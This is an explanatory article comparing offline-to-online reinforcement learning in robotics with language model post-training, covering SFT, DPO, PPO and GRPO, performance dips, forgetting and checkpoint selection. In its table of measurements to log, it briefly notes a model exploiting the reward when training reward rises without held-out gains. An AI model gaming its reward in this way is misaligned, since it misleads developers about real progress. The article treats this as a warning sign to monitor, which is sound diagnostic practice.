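# Lessons from offline-to-online reinforcement learning in robotics for language model post-training

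## How robots and language models are trained, first offline and then online

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system in two stages. In the offline stage, the system learns from a fixed dataset, such as recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. In the online stage, it acts on its own and learns from the results. Learning from recordings first lets a robot skip a long period of blind trial and error, which is slow on real hardware and sometimes breaks things. Learning from its own attempts then gives it a chance to do better than the people in the recordings. Researchers in robotics and control have worked on the transition between the stages for years, partly because performance often falls there before it rises.

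Large language models go through a similar sequence. Developers first train them on fixed collections of example answers and judgements about answers, then let them generate their own answers and reward the good ones. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats both robot learning and language model training as online reinforcement learning with "offline priors", meaning any knowledge or data the learner has before it starts to act. Applying advice from one field to the other still calls for caution, because the advice does not always hold even within control. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes choices for the online stage that work well in one setting and fail in another.

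### Reinforcement learning in one small task

A robot arm might have to pick up a block and drop it in a bin. At each moment the arm is in some *state* (s), which here means the camera image and the joint positions. The controller picks an *action* (a), a small movement of the arm or gripper. The action leads to a new state and a *reward* (r), which is 1 when the block lands in the bin and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the attempt. Many set-ups multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay, so that a quick success counts for more than a slow one. The *policy* (π) gives the probability of each action in each state, and in all the systems here it is a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that covers the basics through to language models, uses the same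 symbols.

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the robot follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows that policy. Suppose the gripper is around the block and the robot can grip it firmly or lightly. The block ends up in the bin nine times in ten after a firm grip and five times in ten after a light one, and the current policy grips firmly three times in four. With no discounting, Q is 0.9 for the firm grip and 0.5 for the light one, and V is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. An action's *advantage* is Q minus V, which is +0.1 for the firm grip and −0.3 for the light one. Many training methods work mainly by making actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

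These numbers are not known in advance, so they have to be estimated. A learned estimate of V or Q is called a *value function*, and the network that represents it is the *critic*. There are two basic ways to train a critic.

The simpler way is to wait until the robot finishes the attempt, then move the critic's estimate towards the total reward the attempt earned, called the *Monte Carlo return*. After a firm grip, the target is 1 if the object ends up in the bin and 0 if it ends up on the floor, and over many attempts the estimate settles near 0.9. The Monte Carlo return is right on average but noisy, and it describes only the policy that produced the attempt.

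*Bootstrapping* does without the wait. The target is the reward from one step plus the critic's own estimate for the next:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.6 to the state "block in the gripper". A single recorded firm grip that leads to this state gives a target of 0 + 0.6, regardless of what happened afterwards. The critic can therefore learn from isolated steps and combine parts of different recordings. If one operator gripped the block well but carried it badly, and another did the reverse, a bootstrapped critic can still learn that the good grip followed by the good carry would have succeeded.

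The drawback is that part of the target is a guess. If 0.6 is wrong, the error passes back to the value estimate for the grip, and from there to the estimate for the step before. A worse problem arises offline, where the policy chooses a′ and the recordings may contain nothing like it. The critic then estimates the value of a′ without relevant data. Many offline methods guard against this with *pessimism*, deliberately low value estimates for actions the dataset does not support.

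Generalized advantage estimation, a standard way of computing advantages, mixes the two kinds of target. Its setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 it uses the Monte Carlo return, and lower values rely more on the critic's estimates. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.95 as the typical choice.

### The robot sequence

A robot's fixed dataset may hold demonstrations by human operators, runs of a hand-written program or logs from an earlier controller. Whatever produced the data is called the *behaviour policy*. The simplest way to use this data is imitation, in which the new policy learns to output the recorded action in each recorded state. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards. It typically trains a Q-critic by bootstrapping on the stored steps and shifts the policy towards the actions the critic scores highly. The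 policy can then improve on the average recording without running the robot.

The robot then starts to act. The algorithm in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) begins this online stage with the dataset, trained policy and trained Q-function from the offline stage. New steps go into a store called the replay buffer, often alongside the old data, and the policy and Q-function keep training on samples from it. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) describes a physical robot that researchers pretrained offline with implicit Q-learning and then fine-tuned online with soft actor-critic, which also learns a Q-function. This improved its performance at picking cherries. The survey also cites work in which naive fine-tuning made training unstable because the robot's new experience no longer resembled the offline data.

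Robotics researchers have since developed a second route. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) starts from a policy trained only by supervised learning, such as a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It then applies online reinforcement learning, skipping the full offline reinforcement learning stage, which can be hard to get right. The supervised training can be very broad. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes two such models, Octo and OpenVLA, that first train on the large Open-X-Embodiment collection of robot data and then adapt to a new machine by imitating a smaller set of demonstrations. The same review cites FLaRe, which applies large-scale reinforcement learning to a transformer policy (the network type behind most language models) for long tasks in which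 a robot both moves around and handles objects. This route is much more similar to language model training than the older one is, which affects what can carry over from robotics.

### The language model sequence

A language model assigns probabilities to the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. *Pretraining* teaches it to do this on general text, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called *post-training*, and it usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning (*WildTrace*, 2026).

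*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is imitation again. Given a prompt x and an example answer y*, training lowers

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

that is, it makes each token of the example more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it.

*Preference tuning* uses comparisons, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. The recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022 uses the comparisons to train a separate *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. The probability that answer A is judged better than answer B is modelled as a logistic function of the difference between their scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the stored pairs. It belongs to the offline stage when the set of pairs is fixed.

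In the online stage, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts, each answer is scored, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its scores from a learned reward model. It normally subtracts a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy, the *reference model*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether the final number matches the correct answer or whether the code passes its unit tests.

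According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgement. This summary is useful, but practice is less tidy, as the most fully documented recent example shows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, published with their data, code and intermediate versions. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with SFT on about 2.27 million examples, then DPO on 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Other models wrote most of the reasoning in the SFT examples, so in robotics terms the behaviour policy was largely a set of stronger language models.

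Preference tuning here was meant to improve reasoning rather than to match people's tastes. The better answer in each pair came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion. A development version had an average score of 70.3 before this step. Training it to imitate the better answers lowered the average to 64.5, while training it on the contrast between the better and worse answers raised it to 72.9. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.6 after SFT, 62.7 after DPO and 64.6 after reinforcement learning.

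Other developers leave out the DPO stage. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks such as software repair, then on general conversation. Because skills from earlier stages had weakened, a final distillation stage trains the model to match its own earlier versions on text it generates itself. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, the developers chose to score fresh answers with an existing preference-trained reward model instead of using DPO, so that the reward would apply to what the model itself writes. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* model page, that model's developers trained separate experts for different domains, each by SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merged them into one model by distillation.

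The order "offline, then online" is a convention with many variants. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining, SFT and suitable forms of reinforcement learning can all share one objective, with only the mixture of data changing over time. A staged recipe is then the special case in which the mixture changes abruptly. Robot training that keeps old recordings in the replay buffer already makes the boundary between stages less sharp in a similar way.

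Training is *offline* when the dataset is fixed and *online* when it grows during training. Data is *on-policy* if the current version of the model produced it, and *off-policy* otherwise. These two distinctions are easy to confuse, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate. A robot that learns online from a replay buffer full of last week's attempts, for example, is training mostly off-policy.

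### Text generation as a decision process

Yuan and colleagues define the states and actions for reinforcement learning on text in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which the model draws from a fixed vocabulary. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old text with that token added. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token, and in most set-ups the only reward from the task arrives then.

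Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model has written "17 × 6 = 10". If the next token is "2", the answer will be right and the reward will be 1. If it is "3", the answer will probably be wrong, unless the model corrects it later. Rewards are usually not discounted, so the return from every position in the answer equals the final reward, and V of a half-written answer is the chance that it ends up correct. The reward can come after many tokens. The reasoning models in *Olmo 3* wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average during reinforcement learning.

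Lambert instead treats the whole answer as one action that earns one reward, with no state transitions. Both descriptions are legitimate for a single answer, and the choice between them determines whether a method tries to tell good tokens from bad ones within the answer. Neither quite fits a model that works as an agent. When the model runs a command or searches the web, the reply comes from outside and can vary, so the transition no longer consists of just appending the model's own token. The GLM-5 team computed the loss only on tokens the model wrote, not on the environment's replies, and discarded attempts that failed because the test environment had crashed, a problem familiar in robotics.

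### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) comes from general reinforcement learning, and InstructGPT used it. The current model generates a batch of answers, a critic estimates V at each token, and the rewards and estimates together give each token an advantage. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each token accordingly, within limits. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

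$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, a good token that had probability 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much. PPO trains its critic, which language model researchers call the *value model*, alongside the policy. Developers often start the value model as a copy of a reward model, as with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Unlike the critic in most offline robot learning, the value model estimates V rather than Q and learns from fresh answers rather than stored data.

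Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains no critic, which saves the memory and computation of a second large network. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, and *Olmo 3* removed such groups. It also skipped the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Under GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to filler. *A Brief Overview* (2026)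 lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. Yuan and colleagues argue that, for this reason, PPO can ultimately perform better on hard problems if its critic is accurate. Most recent open recipes use GRPO or a variant of it, including those for GLM-5, Olmo 3, Rufus-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How the parts correspond

| | Robot control | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Camera images, joint positions | Prompt and the tokens so far |
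| Action | A movement, usually a set of real numbers | One token from a fixed vocabulary |
| Transition | Physics, partly unpredictable | The token joins the text; tools add outside replies |
| Reward | Task success, or a score at each step | A check or a learned score, usually at the end |
| Fixed dataset | Demonstrations and logs of earlier runs | Example answers and preference pairs |
| Behaviour policy | Human operators, programs, earlier controllers | Human writers, other language models |
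| Offline stage | Imitation or offline reinforcement learning | SFT, often followed by DPO |
| What the online stage inherits | Policy, often a Q-critic and the old data | Policy, sometimes a reference model or a reward model |
| Online data | New attempts, often mixed with old ones | Mostly fresh answers from the current model |
| Critic online | Usually a bootstrapped Q-function | A V-function in PPO, none in GRPO |

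The largest mismatch is in what the online stage inherits, though the table row obscures it. Robot researchers have worried a great deal about how to transfer a Q-critic to the online stage, but the usual language model recipe doesn't have one. The learned reward model in RLHF also has no fixed counterpart in the older robot recipe, where a sensor or a person can often confirm success.

### Questions to ask of any finding

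Several differences between robotics and language model training determine whether a result from one applies to the other. Each difference raises a question about the experiment that produced the result.

1. Were the actions continuous or discrete? A gripper can move in endlessly many ways, and any dataset contains only a few of them. A language model works with a finite vocabulary and computes a probability for every token in it, though the number of possible whole answers is still astronomical.

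2. Did the method bootstrap a critic, train one on complete returns, or do without? A failure that starts with a critic's guess about actions outside the data needs such a critic in order to happen.

3. How broad was the training before the online stage? Many robot experiments begin with a small network and recordings of a single task. A language model, or a large vision-language-action model, arrives with far more behaviour that could help, and far more that careless training could destroy.

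4. What did a bad trial cost? A robot that drops the block needs someone to put it back, and one that hits the table may need repair. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem costs computing time, which is not negligible: the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them. An agent with access to real files or accounts is nearer to the robot.

5. Was there one task or many? With a single task, success on that task tells most of the story. A language model that improves at mathematics may have become worse at something nobody measured during the run.

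6. Was the reward exact or learned? A unit test that passes can still miss a bug, but its verdict does not drift as the model's answers change. A reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and the further the policy moves from the kind of answer in that set, the less its scores mean. Robots meet the same problem when a network judges success from camera images.

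## Judging an offline-trained model as a starting point

The online stage starts from a saved version of the model, called a *checkpoint*. The offline stage usually produces several, which may come from different points in one training run, different datasets or different methods. In both robotics and language modelling, the checkpoint with the highest test score is often the wrong one to choose, because performance can fall when the online stage begins and because some checkpoints learn far more from that stage than others.

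### Measuring the fall

*Initial unlearning* is a drop in performance at the start of online training, from which the model may recover. *Forgetting* is the loss of something the model learned offline that further online training does not restore. The two can produce the same learning curve early in a run, so telling them apart requires either waiting to see whether performance recovers or testing individual skills separately.

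Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, define the depth of the drop as

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \ldots) - p_0}{p_0},$$

where p₀ is the score of the offline policy and p₁, p₂ and so on are the scores during the online stage. *Recovery time* is the number of online steps until the score is back at p₀. *Cumulative regret* adds up, over the whole run, the gap between what the best possible policy would have earned and what the learner actually earned.

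Suppose two robots both start with a 60% success rate on a task where the best possible policy reaches 90%. Each makes 600 attempts, in blocks of 100.

| | Start | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 60% | 45% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Robot B | 60% | 58% | 57% | 57% | 58% | 58% | 59% |

Robot A's drop has a depth of −50%, and it recovers in the fourth block. Its regret is 45 + 60 + 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 195 lost successes. Robot B's drop is only −5%, but it never recovers, and its regret is 193. The two runs have nearly the same regret and B's drop is shallower, yet A ends 21 points ahead. Leaving the starting policy unchanged would have lost 180 successes. After one more block at 80%, A's total would be 205 lost successes, fewer than the 210 for the unchanged policy.

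The depth formula is misleading when the starting score is close to zero, since a fall from 2% to 1% also counts as −50%. It also exaggerates noise because it uses the worst of many measurements. If a policy has a steady success rate of 60% and gets 20 test attempts at each of ten checkpoints, the worst result averages about 43%. Measuring the starting policy several times before any training shows how much of an apparent drop is noise.

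### Falls and recoveries in control

Wang and colleagues took near-optimal policies for simulated robots and continued training them online with three methods, each with some protection against making the policy worse. One keeps a fixed copy of the offline policy, one penalises changes to the policy, and one uses an ensemble of pessimistic critics. With every method, the policy degraded in at least one of the two environments.

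They then fine-tuned policies of different quality with soft actor-critic, which explores widely. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, performance fell further for the better policies. In the other two environments, every policy dropped to nearly random performance before recovering. The fine-tuned policies eventually outperformed soft actor-critic trained from scratch.

One likely cause is a wrong value estimate for a state that is not in the dataset. Suppose the offline policy correctly prefers action a₀ in state s₀, while action a₁ leads to a state s₁ outside the dataset. Offline training never corrects the critic's estimate for s₁, which may be far too high. Once online, the robot tries a₁ and reaches s₁, and the bootstrapped update passes the inflated value back to a₁. The robot then prefers the worse action until enough bad results bring the estimate down. A pessimistic critic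 does not fully prevent this, because its estimates are reliably low only in states the dataset covers.

Wang and colleagues continued training online with three cautious offline algorithms, InAC, IQL and AWAC. All three largely prevented the drop in performance, though IQL was the least effective. But in a couple of environments, soft actor-critic reached much higher final performance. The team's own method switches between the offline policy and an exploring one according to a running estimate of performance, and it learned quickly with much smaller drops. Still, their main comparison leaves a practical choice between a temporary drop and slow progress, which depends on how much harm a drop would do. In their example of a controller for a hospital's heating, even a short drop would be unacceptable.

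*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes how long a dip lasts. Its method, HiP3, learns to predict how the environment responds, trains a pool of policies partly on those predictions, and chooses among them online. In 18 of 24 runs, performance returned to its starting level within 20,000 online steps. The median recovery took 12,000 steps and the slowest took 38,000, out of 100,000 in total. Medians ranged from 17,000 to 26,000 steps for the one-legged Hopper robot and from 7,000 to 11,000 for HalfCheetah. Dips were deeper on average when the researchers changed the online task, for example by raising gravity.

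These results all come from simulations of two machines, trained on mediocre or random recordings, so the step counts don't predict results for other systems. For a sense of scale, at these step counts a real robot that acts ten times a second would spend 20 minutes performing below its starting level in the median case and about an hour in the worst.

### Skills that disappear out of sight

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) had already found lasting losses in performance in two video games and a simulated robot arm. None of the pretraining used pessimism, so low offline value estimates cannot explain these losses. The paper divides a task into states the model meets early and states it reaches only after doing the early part well. While the model trains on the early states, the same network's behaviour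 in the later ones deteriorates, and nothing corrects it because the model isn't visiting them.

This can happen for two reasons. The first is a *state coverage gap*, where pretraining taught only the later part of the task. The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy could do only the last two steps. It forgot them while learning the first two, and ended up no better than a policy trained from scratch. When the researchers also trained it to reproduce the pretrained policy's actions on stored states, it completed all four steps 80% of the time.

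The second is an *imperfect cloning gap*, where the policy imitates an expert well but imperfectly, and small early errors stop it from reaching later states. In the dungeon game NetHack, the team started from a policy trained to imitate 115 billion steps of play by a rule-based program. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it never recovered. When the team added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy's choices in the states visited during fine-tuning, the score rose to more than 10,000.

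Performance can recover during fine-tuning without the old skill coming back. When the fine-tuned arm eventually relearned how to push the object around the wall, it assigned much lower probability than before to the pretrained policy's actions. It had found a different solution, which took as much training as learning one from scratch. To detect this, Wołczyk and colleagues started test episodes directly in the later part of the task. The equivalent for a language model is to test it on a fixed set of prompts from areas that the reinforcement learning does not cover.

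### Whether language models show the same fall

Most of the evidence for language models compares scores before and after reinforcement learning, and scores on the trained task usually rise. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), GRPO raised an SFT checkpoint's score from 46.7% to 48.5% on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and from 47.3% to 51.0% on problems from the 2025 ICPC, a university contest. Olmo 3's AIME score also rose during reinforcement learning.

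Such results rule out lasting damage to the measured skill, but performance could have dropped briefly between the two measurements. The coding team also selected step 39 of its run by held-out performance, and reporting only the best step tends to leave out the bad ones. So the drop seen in robots could also occur in language models without appearing in these results.

It may happen less often with GRPO, because the error that misled the robot in state s₁ can occur only with a bootstrapped critic, which GRPO lacks. With PPO, a badly initialised value model can make a run collapse.

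*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three starting points for a 4-billion-parameter customer service agent. The first was the original model. The second had learned to imitate a larger expert model's successful attempts. The third had made its own attempts, after which the expert marked each wrong action, explained the mistake and supplied a correction. This model was then trained to write the explanation and the corrected action, with its own mistake still in its context.

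Before reinforcement learning, the original model solved 47.8% of held-out tasks, the imitator 53.3% and the critique-trained model 60.3%. All three then went through 300 steps of GRPO with identical settings. The imitator ended with more reward on the training tasks than the original model, but its held-out success was no higher. The critique-trained model finished about 5 points above both on held-out tasks, and it needed only about 60 steps to match the best held-out result the original model reached during GRPO. The researchers suspect that imitation had taught solutions specific to the training tasks, which the reward then reinforced. The experiment shows that training reward can rise while an advantage on new tasks disappears, but it covered only one model and one benchmark, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

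A model can also lose habits during RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that learned in SFT to answer in the script of the user's language, and did so in 93.5% to 99.1% of cases on one set of tests. The developers warn that a convention like this can disappear quickly if no reward depends on it, even while reasoning scores improve. GLM-5's final distillation stage was a remedy for a similar loss. This resembles how the robot arm forgot its later steps, although Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters.

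### What to log

The reward curve alone would have missed both of those problems. These measurements cover more of the ways a run can go wrong:

| Measurement | What a change can mean |
|---|---|
| Reward on training prompts, beside success on held-out prompts | If only the training reward rises, the model is learning something specific to those prompts or exploiting the reward |
| Share of prompt groups with mixed rewards | Near zero, GRPO has almost nothing to learn from |
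| Answer length | A jump can mean padding, or answers running into the length limit; a sudden fall can mean the model has stopped reasoning |
| Entropy | A rapid fall means the answers are becoming alike, which leaves less for later training to choose between |
| Distance from the starting model | A steady climb without better held-out results suggests change with no benefit |
| Skills outside the training task | A lasting decline is forgetting |

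*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. At one position it is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the vocabulary, and the log should record its average over many positions. For the distance from the start, the usual estimate takes fresh answers y from the current model and averages

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x),$$

where π₀ is the starting model. This average estimates the KL divergence between the two. It tends to grow with answer length, so a per-token version makes runs easier to compare.

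All of these measurements need a baseline taken before the first update, using the same prompts and sampling settings as later measurements. Early measurements should be frequent, since a short dip is easy to miss. None of the warning signs is decisive alone. For instance, entropy normally falls somewhat as a model becomes more reliable, and longer answers may contain better reasoning.

### Why the offline score is a weak guide

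The largest study of this question is *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025). It used more than a million GPU hours, training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and testing them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

Two common ways of raising the SFT score contributed to the gap. Training for eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two passes but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Training on short examples also raised the score quickly, because they resemble what the model already writes, but left the model with less to gain later. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B's score but lowered the score it reached after reinforcement learning.

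Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples from the SFT data, which rises when a model has started to memorise. The other is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model writes n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over questions. The table gives rank correlations with the final result, where 1 means that the predictor put the checkpoints in exactly the right order.

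| What differed between checkpoints | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

A small example shows why pass@64 helps. Checkpoint A always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. Checkpoint B has a 40% chance of getting each question right. A has the better pass@1, 50% against 40%, but its pass@64 is still 50% while B's is almost 100%. Under GRPO, A learns nothing because the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong, while B's groups are nearly always mixed.

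Pass@64 is not always reliable either. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that their ranks changed greatly between SFT and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the variant trained only on tokens to which the model already gave high probability was the best after SFT and the worst after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k did not always preserve the ranking in these experiments. Kang and colleagues varied the data, whereas this team varied the training objective, which may explain some of the disagreement.

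Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the model that wrote the SFT answers and the model that learns from them. SFT teaches every recorded token equally, including steps towards continuations that the learner would almost never write itself. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on token t by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

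where π_θ is the learner, π_β is the model that wrote the answer, T is the answer's length and γ is 0.999. Suppose a recorded answer continues from token A with B and then C. The writer gave these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but the learner gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The product is 0.06/0.72, so the loss on A would count for about a twelfth of its normal weight. In practice, limits on each ratio make the method gentler. One unlikely token can lower the weight by only about 8%, and it takes a long stretch of them to remove most of it.

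After identical GRPO runs, average accuracy on mathematics was 4 to 6 points higher with PEAR than with ordinary SFT for three of the four models tested. For the fourth, it was 39% with PEAR and 14% with ordinary SFT, but ordinary SFT had done unusually badly on that model. The parameters of PEAR models also changed less during reinforcement learning. Weighting each token only by its own ratio, ignoring the tokens after it, did worse than ordinary SFT on three of four model sizes. PEAR needs token probabilities from the model that generated the data, though a similar open model worked as a substitute.

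Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, report the weakest link between a model's accuracy after SFT and its accuracy after RL. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using 361 versions of the SFT data, most containing deliberate errors. As the proportion of corrupted examples rose to 100%, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, but accuracy after GRPO stayed at about 60%. The correlation between the two scores was essentially zero.

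That correlation is less informative than it looks because even the worst corrupted version finished within 2 points of the clean one, leaving hardly any difference in final scores for the SFT score to predict. The result shows that GRPO can repair bad reasoning on an easy task, but not that checkpoints with widely different prospects would be impossible to tell apart.

### How much offline training a good start needs

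The same experiment shows that some SFT can help a lot. GRPO without SFT reached only 35.0%. Starting with SFT on eight examples of trivial sums with wrong answers, in the right layout, raised the final score to 69.3%. Eight examples with correct sums gave 60.9%. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to help more than training on correct ones, so the difference between those two scores may be largely chance. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns the form of an answer from SFT and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

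GRPO needs groups of answers with mixed rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G answers, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight answers, this is 99% when p is 50% and under 8% when p is 1% or 99%. A starting model can therefore fail to learn from a problem because its answers are almost all wrong or almost all right.

Models are often weak starting points when the output format is unfamiliar. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) reports that, in a programming language with little training data, a model without SFT mostly wrote code with syntax errors. Its answers all scored about equally badly, and training stalled. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern when Llama 3.1 8B generated business process models. Training that started from the general instruction-tuned model settled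 at a syntax score of 0.664, below even the worst run that began with task-specific SFT.

At the other extreme, *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) found that GRPO worked best after 8 to 10 passes of SFT. The checkpoint after 12 passes had the best score before GRPO but barely improved with it, probably because its answers had become too uniform. The coding competition model, however, did best when RL started from its last SFT checkpoint, after three passes. The number of passes alone is not a guide, because the best number depends on the size and variety of the data.

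Model size may also matter. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems in Swahili, with and without SFT before GRPO. SFT added 6.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 12.0 for the 14-billion and 2.0 for the 32-billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and only the 12.0-point gain is clearly larger than the noise. The largest model may have been able to learn the format during GRPO without SFT.

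A related choice is between a *base model*, fresh from pretraining, and an *instruct model*, which has also learned to follow instructions. *Seed-Coder* (2025) built the reasoning version of its 8-billion-parameter code model from the base model, training it first on long worked solutions, many of them from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and then with GRPO. The model therefore still learned by imitation, but from data chosen for the reinforcement learning that would follow, and it did not inherit the habits of a general assistant.

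A model can keep habits from offline training even after online RL. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares two customer support models, one trained directly with GRPO and one trained with SFT to imitate a stronger model before GRPO. The model without SFT gave text answers more often but matched the intended response less often. Both hallucinated less than the stronger model. The developers suspect that SFT passed on the stronger model's preferences about when to answer and when to hand a query on, and that GRPO only partly undid them. The better starting point therefore depends on whether the operator cares more about automation or about matching the intended response.

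There is less evidence on DPO checkpoints as starting points. Olmo 3's scores after each stage aren't enough on their own to tell what reinforcement learning would have achieved straight from the SFT checkpoint. Kang and colleagues tested only GRPO after SFT and left DPO for later work. A developer with both checkpoints can compare their pass@64 and their share of mixed groups, then run a short trial from each. Comparing average scores alone isn't enough, because DPO could raise the average while narrowing the range of answers.

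### Choosing between checkpoints during training

Sometimes the right starting point depends on conditions that can't be known from the offline data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compared optimistic policies, which favour high predicted reward, with pessimistic ones, which favour familiar situations. After fine-tuning on the original task, the pessimistic policies averaged 86.2 and the optimistic ones 57.2. When the researchers changed the physics and the reward, the optimistic policies did better, at 68.2 to 33.8.

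One response is to keep several candidates and use early online results to choose between them. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai do this in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), under a fixed budget of robot interaction. They trained 16 policies offline, using four algorithms with four settings each, and allowed a million online steps in total. Each round used 5,000 steps: 4,000 to train one policy and 1,000 to test it.

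Every policy gets one round at first. After that, the method fits a straight line to each policy's most recent scores, forecasts its score a few rounds ahead and estimates the uncertainty of the forecast. It then trains the policy with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{best score so far} - \text{forecast}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose the best score so far is 70. One policy is forecast to score 66 with an uncertainty of 2, so its gap to the best score is 2.0 times its uncertainty. Another is forecast to score 55 with an uncertainty of 10, so its gap is 1.5 times its uncertainty. The second policy gets the next round because its forecast is uncertain enough that it might still beat 70.

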